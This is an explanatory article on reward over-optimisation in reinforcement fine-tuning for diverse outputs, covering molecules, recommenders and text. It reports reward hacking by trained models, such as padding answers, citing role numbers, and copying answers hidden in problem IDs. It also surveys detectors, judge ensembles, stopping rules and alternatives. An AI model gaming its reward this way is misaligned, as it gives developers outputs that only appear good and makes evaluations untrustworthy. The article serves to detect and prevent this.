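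Models have also exploited diversity rewards. Earlier examples include the wrong answers in *Forty Shades of Blue*, the extremely long answers Hu and colleagues got, and the irrelevant text in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A model can easily raise many diversity scores by padding its answers. Two identical 100-word answers share all their phrases, but adding a different set of 100 random words to each leaves them sharing only about half.

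A subtler shortcut is for the model to mention the role number it was given. An answer that mentions "role 3" differs slightly from one that mentions "role 4", even if both make the same suggestion, so *Forty Shades of Blue* penalises this too. Its quality gate was not always enough, and quality sometimes fell without the penalty for mixing languages.

GLM-4-9B, by contrast, began its answers with unnecessary phrases because the quality score gave higher marks to long answers. The phrases appeared during diversity training, but removing the diversity reward would not have corrected the quality score's bias towards length.

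### Sorting the cases by cause

The cases fall into five groups, although some have more than one cause.

| Cause | Examples | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits something important | Molecules nobody can make, readable text in ugly images, templated replies | Adding the missing property, or a KL penalty |
| The scorer misjudges some outputs | High docking scores for greasy molecules, high quality scores for repetition or padding | Other scores as a check, direct penalties, or pairwise comparisons |
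| One part of the reward is easier to earn than the rest | Recommending the same products to many users | Removing all or most of that part |
| Near misses earn a reward | Products similar to the right one | Rewarding only the right product |
| Diversity earns a reward without quality | Wrong, irrelevant or very long answers | Limiting the diversity reward to good answers |

The greasy molecules belong in the first two groups because docking scores leave out drug-likeness and overestimate how useful greasy molecules would be. A more accurate docking program would correct the overestimate, but it still wouldn't measure whether a chemist could make the molecule or the body could absorb it.

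Checking the outputs a scorer rates highest can help to separate these causes. The molecules with the best docking scores were poor candidates, so the reward itself was flawed, and any method that optimised it well would have found similar ones. SASRec's own top recommendations, however, were varied and reasonably accurate. The problem appeared only when a language model learned from SASRec's scores, and Li and colleagues could correct it without retraining SASRec.

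## Checking a run, choosing when to stop, and cheaper alternatives

Li and colleagues found that their recommender had narrowed by counting how many different products it ranked first, which the reward did not measure. Anyone training a model this way can plan a similar check before starting.

### Before training

It helps to write down the purpose of the run in words that someone could use to judge an output without knowing the reward. The developer of a story-writing tool might want "eight ideas that a reader would call different, each at least as good as the current model's." The developer then needs measures of difference and quality that are not part of the reward.

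A held-out measure is most useful if its mistakes differ from the reward's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the same trained models with both a large reward model, which had learned from the same human preferences as the training reward, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more over-optimisation.

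Independent judges can also disagree with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out judges from different model families. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the choice of judge could therefore decide which model looks better. Before relying on a judge, it is worth having people rate 50 or 100 outputs to see whether it agrees with them.

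The developer should also record the starting model's scores, using the same prompts and sampling settings as in later tests. Scores for something obviously good and something obviously bad make the scale easier to read. Preuer and colleagues, for example, found that real molecules had a distance of 0.22 from their reference set, while strings of randomly chosen carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms had a distance of 58.76. Without these two scores, a reader might not realise how close the reward-trained generators, at 24 to 48, were to the random strings. Two of these generators were tested at different stages, and both moved further from real molecules with more training.

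### During training

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested their models on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run. At each test like this, a developer can plot the reward, held-out quality, held-out diversity, KL divergence and output length. When two of these curves stop moving together, the pattern can help the developer decide what to check.

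| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out quality falls | Over-optimisation | The outputs with the highest rewards |
| Reward rises, held-out diversity falls | The quality part of the reward dominates, or the diversity score has a loophole | Each part of the reward separately |
| Held-out diversity rises, held-out quality falls | Bad outputs earn a diversity reward | Whether the reward needs a quality threshold |
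| Length rises, held-out quality does not | Padding | Scores after cutting all outputs to the same length |
| KL divergence rises, the other curves stay flat | New wording, or drift that the measures miss | A random sample of outputs |
| Reward and KL divergence both stay flat | Too strong a penalty, or equal rewards within most groups | A lower β, and how often rewards differ within a group |

Tracking token entropy as well adds little compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates high entropy with random, unhelpful answers and low entropy with repetitive answers that exploit the reward.

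Averages can hide problems in the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The gap between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence, even in later rounds of training where the averages were close. A simpler check is to plot the held-out quality of the 5% of outputs with the highest rewards.

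### An invented training log

Suppose the developer of the story-writing tool tests a model every 200 steps. The numbers in this log are invented. Quality is a held-out judge's score from 1 to 10, and "ideas" is the number of different ideas among eight stories.

| Step | Reward | Quality | Ideas | KL (nats) | Words per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 210 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3 | 215 |
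| 400 | 0.58 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 6 | 222 |
| 600 | 0.63 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 10 | 231 |
| 800 | 0.67 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 15 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 22 | 335 |
| 1,200 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 31 | 420 |

Before training, the developer decided to keep the most varied checkpoint whose quality is within 0.2 of the best. Steps 200, 400 and 600 qualify, and step 600 has the most ideas. Choosing by reward would have selected step 1,200, whose stories are worse than the starting model's and twice as long.

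The margin of 0.2 allows for noise. If individual story scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each test uses 200 independent stories, the average has a standard error of 1.5/√200 = 0.11. The test can't distinguish 6.5 from 6.6, but a fall to 5.7 is clearly real.

Step 800 is harder to judge. It has slightly more ideas than step 600, and its quality is still above the starting model's. But quality has been falling since step 400, and the stories have grown by 16% since step 600, which suggests padding. A developer who cared much more about variety than quality might have set a wider margin and kept step 800. Setting the margin in advance prevents the developer from choosing one to fit a preferred result.

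The developer can use the same log to decide when to stop. If the rule were to stop after two tests in a row outside the margin, the run would end at step 1,000 and the developer would go back to step 600. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on new prompts, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. If all seven checkpoints were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 0.14 too high.

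*EvalStop* (2026) uses scores on separate evaluation tasks to automate stopping for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. In a simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimised, it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and it reduced wasted computing by 22%. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point or when the loss levelled off, either flagged far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many over-optimised ones.

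Together, these figures imply that roughly 40% or more of the simulated runs were over-optimised. If a company instead had 1,000 runs and only 50 were over-optimised, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would flag about 14 healthy runs. Even a detector that caught all 50 bad runs would then have a precision of only 78%.

### Comparing finished models

Training a method with a single value of λ gives only one combination of accuracy and diversity. Suppose one method scores 0.150 on accuracy and 0.36 on diversity, while another scores 0.140 and 0.40. Each is better on one measure, so these scores don't show which method is better overall. Training each method with several values of λ gives a set of points for each. Within each set, the points that no other point beats on both measures form that method's frontier. One can then compare the methods' diversity at the same accuracy, or accuracy at the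 same diversity.

A new method should also beat a simple mixture of existing models. If a service gives a random half of its users one model and the other half another, its average accuracy and average diversity per list fall halfway between the two. Changing the shares gives every point on the straight line between them. A method below that line adds nothing that random assignment couldn't provide. (This doesn't hold for measures across users, such as catalogue coverage.)

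Differences between training runs can be as large as differences between methods, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Three are often too few. Even if a new method beats the old one in all three pairs of runs, an exact randomisation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/8 = 0.25, because there are only eight ways to swap the labels within the pairs. It takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Afrin and Shihab ran a training comparison with three seeds and could neither establish a benefit nor rule one out. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most of their settings.

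Controls help to explain why a model changed:

- A random reward keeps the algorithm and the number of updates but removes the information in the score. If diversity falls just as much, the reward is probably not the cause. In the beauty-product experiment, a random reward left the variety of first-place products almost unchanged.
- Training on one part of the reward shows what that part teaches. This was how Li and colleagues traced the narrowing to SASRec's item averages.
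- Training on quality alone, for the same number of steps, shows what the diversity reward adds.
- Re-ranking or re-prompting the starting model shows whether the improvement needed training at all.

People should then read some of the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. A random sample shows what users will usually get, while the outputs with the highest rewards are more likely to reveal a loophole. People should also read outputs that rank high on the reward but low on the held-out judge. To assess diversity, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked people to rate how different two outputs were on a four-point scale. Agreement between raters was 0.87 for stories but only 0.54 for poems, so comparisons of poems may need more raters.

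### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that an output can't score well because of a mistake that only one of them makes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for ensembles using simulated preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues tested them with human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion.

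In one study, researchers pretrained a small language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

For summaries of Reddit posts, a single reward model chose outputs that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. These win rates may be too high because the judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models.

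Averaging reward models didn't help with errors that they all shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was rewarded for quality, and left out more numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much independent information J judges provide when their errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

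effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges is not a reliable warning either. If every judge overrates padding, they will all give a padded answer a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such a shared error, so developers need outside evidence, such as verified answers or human ratings.

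In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and judges scored the answers to choose one. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for only 10%. Across the possible panels, using five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly gave more correct answers than the plain average.

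One such alternative is to use the lowest score in the ensemble, and another is to reduce the reward when the scores disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes both. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between most methods of combining scores, though using the lowest score usually gave worse results.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the reward models share most of their parameters or developers average the parameters of several models into one. However, models that share the same pretraining are more likely to share errors.

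### New comparisons during training

Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of updating the proxy during training, with a large gold model as the judge. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the policy's latest outputs for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and optimised a small language model against it.

Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Without new data, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats, but it stayed positive with four rounds of data, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

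Starting each round from the original supervised model gave the most reliable results. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model may not be able to repair a policy that has already over-optimised, so developers should keep early checkpoints and restart from one after fixing the reward.

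### Detecting reward hacking in single outputs

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a vector and discards information that doesn't help to predict preferences. The method measures how far a new answer's vector, s, is from those of the supervised model's answers:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the supervised model's vectors, and Σ describes how they vary. A difference adds more to the distance in a direction where those vectors hardly vary. Across four language models, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers.

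Developers can also subtract this distance from the reward. On one set of safety prompts, Qwen2.5-7B trained with InfoRM won 31.5% of comparisons against a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 35.5%. With the distance penalty added, it won 35.5% and lost 20.6%. However, a policy trained to keep the distance small may learn to make mistakes that the detector misses, so the distance is no longer an independent check. The penalty could also conflict with a diversity reward, because a good but unusual answer may look like an outlier.

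TRACE, a method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), detects shortcuts by cutting off a model's written reasoning at different points and measuring how much reward the model can already earn. For example, if a mathematics problem's identification number happens to contain the answer, a model that copies it can answer correctly after a few lines, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. TRACE detected hacking over 65% better than the strongest model used to check the full reasoning for signs of cheating, and over 30% better than a smaller such model on code. It would be less useful for stories or recommendations, where there may be no reasoning to cut.

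*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for games and control tasks. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the reward and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined system had a precision of 78.4% and detected 81.7% of the hacking. The method may not carry over to most language models and recommenders, because software could measure the true objective in these tasks.

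### Re-ranking and temperature

Generating more candidates and selecting a good, varied set often takes fewer resources than other alternatives to training. GPTRec beat re-ranking in three of four comparisons, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Re-ranking lets developers change the weight of diversity at any time, without the new training run that a trained model would need.

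The disadvantage of re-ranking is that every request takes more compute. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating a million answers, and re-ranking requires eight candidates for each answer shown. Each request then needs seven extra answers, so after about 143,000 requests re-ranking has used more compute than training would have.

Raising the sampling temperature, T, takes no extra compute. It replaces each next token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose there are two good options for the next token, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, and a bad one with probability 0.01. At T = 1.4, the probabilities become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.033. This makes the less common good token nearly twice as likely, but the bad one more than three times as likely. If the same risk applied to each of 100 tokens, the chance of avoiding every bad token would fall from 37%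 to 4%.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a way to limit this damage. The model first writes a plan at a temperature of 1.2, then turns it into a full answer at the default temperature. The method takes two calls, but it uses the riskier temperature only for the plan.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling instead changes the prompt to ask a language model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues developed it after finding that people's ratings favour typical text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability.

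If a reward model learns this preference, it adds α · log π₀(y) to an answer's reward, where α measures the strength of the preference. The best policy with a KL penalty is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true reward/β)

When α equals β, the exponent is 2. Two equally good answers that the pretrained model produced in a ratio of 3:1 would then appear in a ratio of 9:1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for several jokes with their probabilities produces variety closer to that of the pretraining data. In creative writing, asking for responses with probabilities made an automatic diversity score 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary prompts. The table shows people's ratings, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

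| Task | One answer per request | Several answers in a list | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the probabilities made little difference on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the correct ones with probabilities and 92.4% without. For GPT-4o, the probabilities reduced coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%.

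Verbalized sampling can recover some of the variety that training removes. On poems, a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After supervised and preference training, the score was 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The method also worked alongside higher temperatures and gave a better balance of quality and diversity than ordinary prompts on both models tested.

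Verbalized sampling takes little extra computation when someone wants five ideas, but if they want only one, the model generates four answers they don't use. Smaller models also lost some quality and gained less diversity than larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may benefit more.

Varied outputs don't necessarily follow the requested distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the requested distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that such models can describe the target distribution correctly in one reply, but that restoring diversity is not enough to make their outputs match it. If the proportions matter, as in a simulated survey, a program can get the probabilities from the model once and sample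 from them.

### Correcting popularity bias with supervised training

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduced popularity bias without reinforcement learning. Its recommender, Ghost, represents each product as a sequence of codes. In an ordinary system, a niche product may have to compete with popular ones at every code. Supervised training mostly lowers the probabilities of the niche product's codes, because they are rarely the right answer in the training data.

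Ghost first assigns codes to the most popular 20% of products. Each remaining product gets all the codes of the most similar popular product, plus a few of its own. The model therefore chooses between the two products at only one point, where it either stops at the popular product or continues to the niche one.

Ghost also adds a penalty to the loss when the right answer is a niche product. The penalty is −α · log(1 − P) for each code of certain similar popular products, where P is the probability the model gives that code and α is the penalty's weight. Giving such a product a high probability therefore raises the loss.

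Across three sets of Amazon data, Ghost raised the hit rate for niche products by an average of 64% compared with the standard recommenders, but its overall hit rate was about 7% lower than the strongest recommender's. The table shows hit rates for lists of ten video games and related products.

| Recommender | All products | Niche products | Average popularity of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
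| LC-Rec, a standard recommender | 9.38% | 2.44% | 150.6 |
| Re-weighting and re-ranking | 8.77% | 3.15% | 141.5 |
| Ghost | 8.40% | 3.92% | 106.1 |

No method tested beats any of these three on both hit rates. But giving Ghost to a random 62% of users and LC-Rec to the rest would match the overall hit rate of re-weighting and re-ranking, with a niche hit rate of 3.36% instead of 3.15%, so Ghost made the older correction unnecessary on this test.

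The new codes produced most of Ghost's gain. For musical instruments, removing the penalty lowered its hit rate on niche products from 1.73% to 1.61%, while removing the new codes lowered it to 0.95%, the same as for a comparable ordinary recommender. Raising α above 0.1 lowered accuracy and made the recommendations more popular on average, although the penalty was meant to make them less popular.

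Ghost doesn't need extra candidates when making recommendations, but developers have to assign new codes and retrain the recommender. Yin and colleagues compared it with other supervised methods and re-ranking, but not with reinforcement fine-tuning for the same goal. Ghost is a reasonable first choice for a team that is building a new recommender and mainly wants to reduce popularity bias. It is less suitable for a team whose goal depends on how the items in a list combine, because its loss scores one item at a time.

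### When reinforcement fine-tuning is worth trying

Reinforcement fine-tuning makes most sense when the goal depends on a complete output or a set of outputs, and when the model will serve enough requests to justify the cost of training. It also suits services that must respond too quickly to generate many candidates. The developer needs access to the model's parameters and a quality score that stays reliable when the model is trained to maximise it. Someone using a commercial chatbot for occasional brainstorming has neither, and would do better to change the prompt.

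The choice between re-ranking and training also depends on how often the starting model already produces good outputs of the wanted kind. If a third of its outputs qualify, re-ranking a handful of candidates is usually enough. If only 1% do, re-ranking needs about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of finding one. Training can still work at that rate. With eight outputs sampled per prompt, about 8% of prompts would yield at least one that qualifies, so a run over 10,000 prompts would have roughly 770 groups to learn from. If only one output in a million qualifies, the same run would probably never produce one, and the developer would first need supervised examples.
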